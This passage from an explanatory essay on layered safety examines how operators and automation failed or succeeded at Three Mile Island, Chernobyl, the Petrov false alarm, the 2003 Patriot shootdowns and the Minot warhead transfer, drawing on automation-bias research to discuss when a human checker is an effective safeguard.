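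The NRC also had warnings but notified none of the plants. One of its officials pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large power company, sent the agency an analysis of the same problem. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, could not get his superiors to act, so he bought his own ticket to Washington and took the matter to two of the commissioners a few days before the accident. Davis-Besse's owner had meanwhile changed its own instructions to tell operators to rule out a leak from the pressuriser before stopping the injection, but the crew at Three Mile Island never received that instruction.

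An even earlier case occurred in August 1974, when a relief valve broke and stuck open at Beznau in Switzerland. An operator isolated it within about three minutes. Engineers from Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, wrote a report within two weeks. The NRC sent the report to US plants under a covering letter from Ross (1979), in *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences*, dated 25 September 1979, six months after the Three Mile Island accident.

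### How far the operators were to blame

The Kemeny Commission found that the operators' mistakes turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also faulted their training, their procedures, the manufacturer and the NRC. Derivan thinks this was still unfair to the operators. He writes that Babcock & Wilcox taught candidates to cut back the injection when the pressuriser filled, and would fail those who did not, because its own engineers had not understood how the plant would behave with a leak at the top of the pressuriser. He compares the crew to drivers trained on a simulator whose maker knew nothing about skidding on ice. He also suspects that investigators played down the manufacturer's ignorance because of a coming lawsuit and the other reactors still in service, though this is only his inference.

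About a dozen operators at two plants made the same decision 18 months apart, which is good evidence that the cause lay in what they had learned. The extra people in the room also provided little protection, because they had taken the same course, trained on the same simulator and were reading the same gauge. Their judgments were close to "complete" dependence on the handbook's scale, so a sixth operator from the same course would probably have agreed with the other five.

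Training explains the first few minutes better than the next two hours, when water was collecting in the containment sump and the building's pressure and temperature were rising. The crew at Three Mile Island took well over two hours to find the leak, compared with about 20 minutes at Davis-Besse. Derivan explains the delay by arguing that once the injection was off, the plant was in a condition no one had analysed or taught, and that nobody should expect good decisions after that point.

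### Who should be able to stop an automatic safeguard

The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started automatically because the pressure was low, and the circuit's designer did not need to know why it might be low. The operators stopped the pumps because of a mistaken theory about the plant. The accident might seem to show that operators should not be able to stop such a safeguard once it has started.

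At Beznau, emergency injection would start only if the pressure and the level in the pressuriser were both low. A valve stuck open and the level was high, so injection did not start. It came on about 11 minutes after the reactor tripped, once the operator had isolated the leak and the steam in the coolant circuit had collapsed, letting the level drop. The designers had built the control circuit on the same mistaken belief that misled the operators at Three Mile Island, but the operator at Beznau responded correctly. Soon after Three Mile Island, the NRC told US plants with this kind of control circuit to start injection on low pressure alone.

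Operators may also have to stop a safeguard that is no longer needed. At Beznau, they shut off the injection by hand when the pressuriser was about 70% full. The leak was closed, so more water would only have filled the pressuriser and forced the valves open again.

The best case for giving operators wide authority comes from Davis-Besse in June 1985, when the plant lost its main supply of water to the steam generators. An operator tried to start the backup supply early and pressed the wrong pair of buttons, which signalled a broken steam pipe at both generators. As the NRC's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008) explains, the automatic system was designed to cut off the backup water to a generator with a broken pipe, so it cut off both. Then several pieces of equipment failed. The crew corrected the mistake and got the water flowing again, partly by working the pumps and valves by hand.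 The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005) cites an NRC estimate that without their intervention the top of the core could have been exposed in 37 minutes and all of it in 41.

Operators therefore need to be able to start a safeguard freely, and to repair or replace one that has failed. But stopping one that is already running should depend on measurements that bear directly on the harm. In April 1979 the NRC gave owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants a rule of this kind. Once low pressure had started the injection, operators had to leave it on for at least 20 minutes and until the reactor water was at least 50°F below boiling, unless the low-pressure emergency pumps had taken over. At Three Mile Island the water was boiling within six minutes, so the rule would have required the crew to keep the pumps running whatever they believed about the valve.

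Under this rule, operators accept some risk of overfilling to avoid a much greater risk of melting the core. It works because overfilling is far less harmful than a melted core and usually leaves operators time to respond. It does not address automation bias, the opposite tendency to trust an automated aid too much.

### Changes to displays, procedures and training

After the accident, the NRC required plants to give operators a direct indication of whether relief valves were open. Plants could do this by sensing the position of the valve's moving parts or by measuring what came out of it. In 1985, the red and green lights for the relief valve at Davis-Besse, which had stuck open eight years earlier, still showed only the command sent to the valve. The plant had added an acoustic monitor that detected the sound of flow in the pipe. This monitor gave the only direct evidence of whether the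 valve was leaking, but an operator in a hurry could still look at the lights instead.

Beznau offers weak evidence that direct indication helps. A reader's comment under Devanney's essay, citing a second official inquiry into Three Mile Island, attributes the Swiss operators' quick response to a mechanical position indicator in their control room. That would explain why they responded in three minutes while the operators at Three Mile Island took more than two hours. But the Westinghouse engineers recommended new alarms to help operators tell whether each relief valve had opened, so the indications at Beznau may also have been incomplete.

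Designers deal with alarm overload by ranking alarms by urgency and suppressing those that only follow from another. When a reactor trips, for example, dozens of readings change as they should, and none of these changes needs an alarm. Suppression carries a risk, because designers have to decide in advance which alarms will not matter, and an unexpected accident may make one of them important.

Procedures changed more deeply. Older ones were written for particular accidents, so an operator first had to work out which accident was happening, and a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. Symptom-based procedures start from a few conditions that must be maintained in any accident, such as enough subcooling and a working way to remove heat, and tell the operator what to do if one of them is lost. If the water is close to boiling, the operator injects more, whether the cause is a stuck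 valve, a broken pipe or something nobody has thought of. The strong and weak links in nuclear weapons are similarly meant to work without anyone predicting the accident.

The rule to cut injection when the pressuriser filled was based on a symptom, and it failed because the pressuriser level was a poor guide to how much water surrounded the fuel. A symptom-based procedure works only if the symptom reliably indicates the harm, and designers have to check that it does so even in accidents that unfold in unusual ways.

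Plants also installed displays that gather the most important safety readings on one screen, such as pressure, temperature and the margin to boiling. New instruments showed whether water covered the core. From 1987, NRC rules generally required plants to test operators on simulators that reproduced their own control rooms. Engineers also have to compare the simulator with how real plants have behaved, because a full-scale copy of the panel would not have helped the crew in 1979 if the program behind it had still made level and pressure move together.

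It is hard to tell how much each of these changes achieved, because plants made many of them at about the same time, alongside new equipment and more inspections. The NRC says that the reforms after the accident made US reactors significantly safer, but its summary does not measure their effects. US power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and have since run for roughly 4,500 more without another core melting. If the risk per reactor-year had stayed the same throughout, the chance of a single accident falling in the first 400 would be about 1 in 12. The record therefore supports the view that reactors became safer but does not prove it, and it does not show how much the control-room changes contributed.

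## Reliance on automation and the person as the final check

The operators at Three Mile Island overrode an automatic system that was responding correctly. People also make the opposite mistake of following automation when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. Such reliance matters for layered safety because designers often make a person the last safeguard when the automation fails.

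### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the person acting as the final check is likely to be badly prepared. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where a computer runs the process and an operator watches it.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The designer can automate only what someone can specify in advance. The operator gets whatever is left, which usually means watching the automation and taking over in the rare and difficult cases when it fails.

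Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator controls the process like a novice and cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also fades without practice.

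An operator who has to take over suddenly also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this feel. A sudden takeover leaves no time for that, and it requires more skill than usual because the process is already behaving abnormally.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but someone must then notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the computer also processes more factors, and faster, than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

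Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Some people were already concerned that automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Automation can still make a plant safer overall, even if it makes the operator worse at handling failures. Suppose a controller fails once a month and the operator mishandles one failure in 100, which gives 0.12 accidents a year. A better controller fails once every ten years, but the operator, now out of practice, mishandles half the failures. That gives 0.05 accidents a year, less than half as many. But a designer who still assumed that the operator would mishandle only one failure in 100 would predict 0.001 accidents a year, which is 50 times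 too low.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or to miss problems it does not report. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not signal it, as when a pilot overlooks a low fuel reading because no warning sounded. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's incorrect output without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down the engine named in a warning although the gauges show that the other one is failing.

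Complacency, failing vigilance and loss of skill are related problems that call for different remedies. Complacency means checking a system too little because it seems reliable, and can go on for years without causing an error if the system keeps working. Vigilance fails during any long, uneventful watch, with or without an automated aid, but rest breaks help. Someone who has lost a skill may notice a fault at once but handle it badly, and needs practice.

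### The experiments

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center and San Francisco State University tested automation bias through the 1990s. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

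Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 in the third row can be calculated from the other figures.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
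| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because they gained about 11 correct responses where the aid worked and lost about six where it didn't. The aid was therefore worth having if all errors were equally serious, but not if an error made when the aid failed was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one.

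The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought it correctly notified them of events about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors.

A second experiment tested remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, they made omission errors on 31% of the opportunities and commission errors on 54%. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that pairs did no better than people working alone on either kind of error. If two people had each missed 31% of the events independently, a pair would have missed only about 10%. The test was somewhat hard on the pairs, because the second student also had a stack of multiplication problems to do. Still, it is direct evidence that checkers' errors are not independent, so a second person helps less than the product rule suggests.

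Telling students that they must verify each instruction had no clear effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside it. Students who were taught about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the automation failed to announce. The teaching probably helped only with wrong instructions because those gave students something to check.

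Professional pilots also made these errors. In simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This finding came from an analysis after the experiment, and these pilots may simply be more careful people. The results give little reason to think that employers can instill this sense of accountability by holding people accountable for their performance.

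People may follow wrong instructions because they discount the other evidence or because they never look at it. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and stated how reliable each source was. The students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that the main problem in the flight tasks was a failure to look, although pilots have less time than students reading a scenario and rarely have such clear reliability figures.

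In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, in teams and individually, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Their conclusion about training fits the omission errors in Skitka's work better than the commission errors, which training did reduce. In 2012, Kate Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of computerised decision aids in medicine and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This effect is much smaller than the one in the students, perhaps because the doctors had more time to form their own view of the case.

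### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest that the Sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

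Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellite's visual picture showed no launch, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he decided this less than five minutes after the alarm began. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and had flaws.

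Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the alarm in the Petrov incident appears to have gone automatically all the way up to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. This contradicts the popular story that Petrov saved the world by keeping the alarm from his superiors. Podvig found no evidence that anyone on the General Staff was preparing to act on the alarm. The most they could have done was ask the political leaders for a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding whether to retaliate. An article Podvig co-wrote in 2000 called the incident "all but disastrous", but he now considers the danger somewhat exaggerated.

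Petrov's judgment was sound, but his best argument depended on the fault producing only a few false launches. He could not have used it if the clouds had produced 500 instead of five. The visual picture was only a partly independent check because it came from the same satellites. Ground radars were a better check, but they could detect a missile only after it had risen above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes after the satellites could. Physics Today reports that the radars showed nothing unusual.

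### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Under the early guidance, crews were not to use automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from a system for fighting a nuclear war. After crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust it and reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper.

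During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired, killing the two airmen aboard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the classification criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them.

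The crew had sent a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power. The system had already used the lack of a reply as one criterion for classifying the aircraft as a missile, so the crew was counting the same evidence twice. A second kind of identification signal might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

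Commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor flew towards the false target, but its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and it hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

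| | Petrov, 1983 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | He judged in under five minutes, and radar could confirm later | About one minute | Very little, as for any ballistic missile |
| Independent evidence | A visual picture, later ground radar, and knowledge of how a war would start | Almost none in the battery | Enough to stop the interceptor, according to an Army board, though Hawley calls this hindsight |
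| Default | Wait for confirmation | Fire in self-defence | Hold fire on standby, but fire automatically once ready |
| Cost of wrongly doubting the machine | Lost minutes of warning, though many Soviet missiles would have survived to retaliate | The battery's radar and crew | A missile strike on the people or places the battery was defending |

The most important difference is the default. Petrov could doubt the warning without preventing a later response. The Patriot crew had been told to trust their system, and they had a minute to decide whether they were about to be killed. But waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

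The crews also faced a base-rate problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the war but only nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. If the system mistook just one flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false targets in addition to the nine real ones. About 18% of its firings would then be at friendly aircraft, even though it had classified almost every aircraft correctly.

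### When a person counts as a safeguard

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) writes that people who want a "human in the loop" for nuclear decisions presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were also in the loop, and they launched the missile themselves. US rules require "positive human control" over weapons like the Patriot, but Hawley writes that in practice this can mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

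Skitka's first experiment gives a rough idea of how weak such a safeguard can be. The students had reliable gauges in front of them, yet they failed on demand 41% of the time when the aid was silent and 65% of the time when it was wrong. Chemical plant analysts usually assume that an operator responding to a good alarm will fail 10% of the time. The students were doing a dull task with nothing at stake, so their failure rates do not carry over directly to reactors or missile batteries. But a person checking automation often has to notice that something is missing, without the alarm that the plant operator gets.

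A person is a useful final check only under certain conditions. The first is enough time to think and, as with the Tornado, for new evidence to arrive. A signature or button press at the end of a one-minute countdown adds little protection.

The person also needs information that the machine's fault has not affected. After Petrov's false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not interfere with both at once. Without such a source, even a conscientious checker has nothing to check the machine's conclusion against.

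Competence includes knowing how the machine tends to fail. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says that this knowledge did not reach crew training. In a briefing after the war, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", the loss of skill Bainbridge had predicted.

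People who have formal authority to refuse must also be free to use it in practice. Petrov was free to report the alarm as false, but investigators later examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for the system's flaws. The US investigation of the Tornado case found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004), and nobody was disciplined. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. An organisation cannot expect people to doubt a system when they should if it has taught them to trust that system without question.

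The last condition, enough real alarms to keep people alert and in practice, is the hardest to meet. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Frequent failures would keep a crew sharp, but a missile system should not fail often. Petrov was suspicious partly because false alarms were common. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 Soviet missile command centres. All but one recognised it as a mistake, but they might have dismissed a real order too.

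A person who doubts a reliable machine can also do harm by overruling its correct decisions. Suppose a machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and a checker catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overrules 1% of its correct decisions. In 100,000 decisions, the checker catches 60 errors and overrules 999 correct decisions, about 17 for each error caught. This is acceptable if overruling a correct decision causes only a short delay, but not if it lets a real missile through.

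The same conditions apply to people who review what AI models produce.

### Designing for a fallible checker

Some tasks should not depend on a person. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is needed whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the harm would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A controller that keeps correcting for a growing leak can hide it until it is beyond control, so the controller should report when it is making unusually large corrections.

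Where a person must judge, designers can show how uncertain the machine is and put the competing evidence beside its advice. Skitka's written scenarios support this, and so does a simulator experiment that John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter reported in 2006. Pilots used an aid that advised them about ice forming on the aircraft. Those who also saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to change course when its advice was wrong. The method depends on the estimate being accurate. A confidence figure calculated from tests against real missiles would have misled a Patriot crew operating among many friendly aircraft, and a machine that fails to detect an unusual situation may report high confidence in a wrong answer.

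Inserting test cases is one way to keep people alert when real ones are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports therefore insert pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. Bainbridge warned against faking failures of the automation itself, because operators would stop trusting it. She mentioned a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

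Test data can also reach live command systems. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting official, without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese missile attack went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and was called off about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

Training away from the live system avoids that risk. The Defense Science Board recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises", and the Army began teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred when operational tests departed from the script.

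The Board also wanted operators to have more control over Patriot. More control helps only if operators have a sound basis for their decisions, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had control and used it to fire. Hawley was more doubtful that people could reliably supervise such a system, though he accepted that only a highly automated defence could cope with many missiles arriving at once.

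Making inaction the default gives the checker the most protection, because a person who is unsure can wait. This works only if the design actually makes waiting the default. The standby order failed because "get ready" also meant "fire", and a separate command to fire would have given the officer the second look that commanders wanted. People may also resist waiting. In another of Skitka's scenarios, students playing a reactor supervisor tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, even if it was the less reliable one, especially when wrongly continuing to run the reactor could release radioactivity. This instinct to act rather than wait is usually safe at a reactor but not at a missile battery.

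Waiting can be dangerous too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Units often had too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came. The Soviet Union could wait in 1983 because its leaders expected enough of their missiles to survive a first strike. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has also allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably not changed, but if leaders did act on a warning alone, an officer in Petrov's position would have only minutes to judge it correctly.

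## Broken procedures, bypassed safeguards and pressure to proceed

An officer with minutes to judge an alarm is trying to make the safeguards work. But people also skip checks and switch safeguards off on purpose, often to finish a job that someone is waiting for. The remedy depends on what the person meant to do, though investigators tend to call both kinds of failure human error.

A slip is an action the person did not intend, such as pressing the wrong pair of buttons at Davis-Besse in 1985. Training does little about slips because the person already knows what to do, but designers can help by separating controls that look alike or making the action easy to undo. A mistake is an intended action that follows a wrong plan, as when the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling. Better displays, training and procedures help with mistakes.

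A routine violation is a rule-breaking shortcut that has become normal in a workplace. People take it because the rule is slow or seems pointless, and because nothing went wrong last time. Reminding them of the rule achieves little. Managers have to remove the reason for the shortcut, by allowing enough time or dropping a useless rule, and then enforce the rules that remain. In an authorised bypass, someone with the authority to do so disables a safeguard, perhaps to test it. This breaks no rule, but the organisation has to control who may approve the bypass, what protects the system while the safeguard is off, and when the bypass ends.

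At first, investigators often lack the evidence they need to sort real actions into these groups. After Chernobyl, they recorded several authorised bypasses as violations and took six years to correct the record.

### The test at Chernobyl

Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a reactor in which water boils in almost 1,700 vertical tubes running through a stack of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons so that they can split more uranium. The water carries away heat and absorbs some neutrons. When more of it turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the chain reaction speeds up and makes still more steam. Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, which outweighs the steam effect at high power, but below about a fifth of full power the steam effect could be the stronger of the two.

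The Chernobyl plant planned a test for 25 April 1986, just before a maintenance shutdown. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would take 40 to 50 seconds to start. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply stopped could run an emergency pump until then. Earlier attempts had failed because the voltage fell too quickly. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), electrical specialists directed the test and thought it had no bearing on nuclear safety, so it received little safety review.

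Operators began lowering the power at 01:00. At 14:00, with the reactor at half power, they disconnected the emergency cooling so that it would not start by accident during the test. Then the electricity grid controller asked the plant to keep generating. The reactor ran at half power for another nine hours with its emergency cooling off, and the night shift had to run the test.

At 00:28 on 26 April, during a switch between two control systems, the power fell to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1% of full power. The test was planned for 700 to 1,000 megawatts. Xenon, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the operators had to withdraw more control rods to raise the power. By 01:00 they had reached 200 megawatts. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer and the senior officer present, decided to run the test at that level.

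The operators had blocked the automatic shutdown triggered by the loss of both turbines so that they could repeat the test if necessary. They also switched on two extra pumps, as planned. The extra flow reduced the steam in the core, so the water absorbed more neutrons and the operators had to withdraw still more control rods.

The rules required the rods in the core to provide a minimum amount of absorption, expressed as a number of standard rods. If this reserve fell to 15 rods, the operators had to shut the reactor down. Calculations after the accident put it at eight just before the test, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International (NEI). The control room had no gauge for it. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) explains that a computer some 50 metres from the control desk calculated the reserve from about 4,000 inputs, which took 10 to 15 minutes. So a figure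 that arrived as the test began could have been based on measurements from 01:08, a minute after the last pump started.

At 01:23:04 the operators cut off the steam to the turbine, and four of the eight pumps began to slow. At 01:23:40 the shift foreman ordered a shutdown, and an operator pressed the emergency button. Three seconds later the monitoring system registered dangerously high and rapidly rising power. A few seconds after that, two explosions lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover and wrecked the building. Two workers died that night or soon after, and radiation sickness killed another 28 people.

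### How the shutdown raised the power

Most of the control rods had an upper part that absorbed neutrons and, hanging below it, 4.5 metres of graphite. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the operators raised the absorber. The core was 7 metres tall. With a rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core and left water in the channel above and below it:

$$\frac{7 - 4.5}{2} = 1.25 \text{ metres at each end}$$

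As each rod started down, its graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the chain reaction there grew stronger. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second and took about three seconds to travel the 1.25 metres, which matches the interval between the button press and the alarms.

The absorbers were entering the top of the core at the same time, and would normally have more than offset this. But xenon had collected in the middle of the core, and the top and bottom were behaving almost like separate reactors, so absorbing neutrons at the top did little to slow the reaction at the bottom. As the bottom heated up, its water boiled, and the steam effect drove the power higher. Full insertion took 18 seconds, but the reactor exploded after six or seven.

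The low reserve made this worse in two ways. It left fewer rods partly inserted, and a partly inserted rod has less water beneath its graphite and an absorber positioned to act at once. Withdrawing rods also made the reactor more sensitive to steam. The shutdown system therefore depended on the reserve, but the operating rules presented the limit only as a way to spread power evenly through the core.

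Engineers had discovered the rod fault in 1983 at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania. The chief design organisation told the other plants that it would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but never imposed the limit. According to the 1992 report, the rods were probably decisive, but it is uncertain what started the surge because the slowing pumps may already have increased the steam.

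### Two international verdicts

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, wrote both reports, known as INSAG-1 and INSAG-7. INSAG-1 relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna four months after the accident. The experts did not mention the rod fault. The group accepted their account and blamed a "series of wilful violations of procedure" together with the reactor's design. In 1991 a Soviet commission compared the staff's actions with the rules in force at the time. INSAG-7 reprinted the commission's findings and withdrew several of the earlier charges.

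| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| An operator's error made the power collapse | The cause is unknown, and equipment may have failed |
| Running below 700 megawatts broke a rule | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling broke a rule | The chief engineer could authorise it, and did |
| The blocked turbine shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
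| Operators switched off the shutdowns for water level and steam pressure | One water-level shutdown stayed active, though staff should have chosen a stricter setting. They were entitled to change the pressure setting |
| Running eight pumps at such high flow broke the rules | No rule forbade eight pumps, but the flow through some of them exceeded its limit |
| Operators ignored a printout showing too few rods in the core | The reserve was below its limit, but they probably did not know the figure |

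The charges over the rod reserve, the water-level setting and the pump flow therefore stood. The commission still counted disconnecting the emergency cooling as a violation, because another procedure required the system to be ready, while the advisory group considered the disconnection permitted. Of these, only the low rod reserve helped cause the explosion. The group most harshly criticized the staff for changing the test on the spot, instead of stopping to think, when they could not reach the planned power. That decision broke no operating limit.

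INSAG-7 moved much of the blame to the design and to poor "safety culture", a term the group had coined in 1986 for the attitudes and practices that make safety a priority. It criticized the safety culture of designers and regulators as well as operators. The designers had known that a low reserve was dangerous, but provided no alarm or automatic shutdown for it and left the operators to enforce a written limit.

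### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov (1991), who spent almost four years in prison for his part in the accident, blamed it solely on the design in *How it was*. He admitted that the staff had overlooked the fall in the reserve, but pointed out that they had no suitable instrument to measure it. He remembered the computer taking about five minutes to calculate it, which was still too slow to be useful while conditions were changing.

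Dyatlov found the 1992 revision unfair too. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), he insisted that the operator had pressed the button calmly because the test was over, so the shutdown caused the surge rather than coming too late to stop it. He had chosen the 700-megawatt level himself, for a separate valve test that needed more steam, and 200 megawatts was enough for the turbine. He also calculated that a change of 25 rods alters the steam effect by 0.5 percentage points, so the fall from 15 rods to eight added only 0.14 points to an effect of 2.5 to 3%.

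That calculation is fair but incomplete, because the number of rods starting from the very top also determined how much the shutdown itself raised the power. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in the verdict, but the commission's findings support him on the main point, because the rules allowed most of what the staff did and no alarm warned them of the danger. "Sole reason" is still too strong. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, although nobody had checked this by calculation. After the power collapsed, the reactor was in a state that no one had analysed, and the staff could have abandoned the test, though shutting down might have been dangerous even then.

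Most of the protections disabled at Chernobyl were bypassed with authorisation, and the operators seem to have let the reactivity reserve fall too low more out of ignorance than defiance. Punishing them addressed neither the authorisation of bypasses nor the ignorance.

### The warheads that left Minot

A clearer case of routine violation comes from the US Air Force. On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried 12 cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring the missiles and none should have had a warhead, but six did.

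The missiles hung from racks called pylons, six to a rack. Staff at Minot had changed the plan to substitute one pylon for another. Raaberg found in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* that the squadron disregarded its printed schedule and worked from informal slides, and that the change did not carry over from one to the other. A crew therefore went to fetch the original pylon, which still held its warheads.

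The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes four checks that should have caught the error:

1. The team that opened the storage building had to establish what every missile in it contained, which should take about 45 minutes. It did not do so properly.
2. The towing crew had to verify the payload before moving the pylon. It started hooking up the trailer while the first inspection was still under way, and never looked.
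3. The aircraft's crew chief had to verify the payload before accepting it, and did not.
4. The bomber's navigator had to check all 12 missiles, but looked at one, on the harmless pylon.

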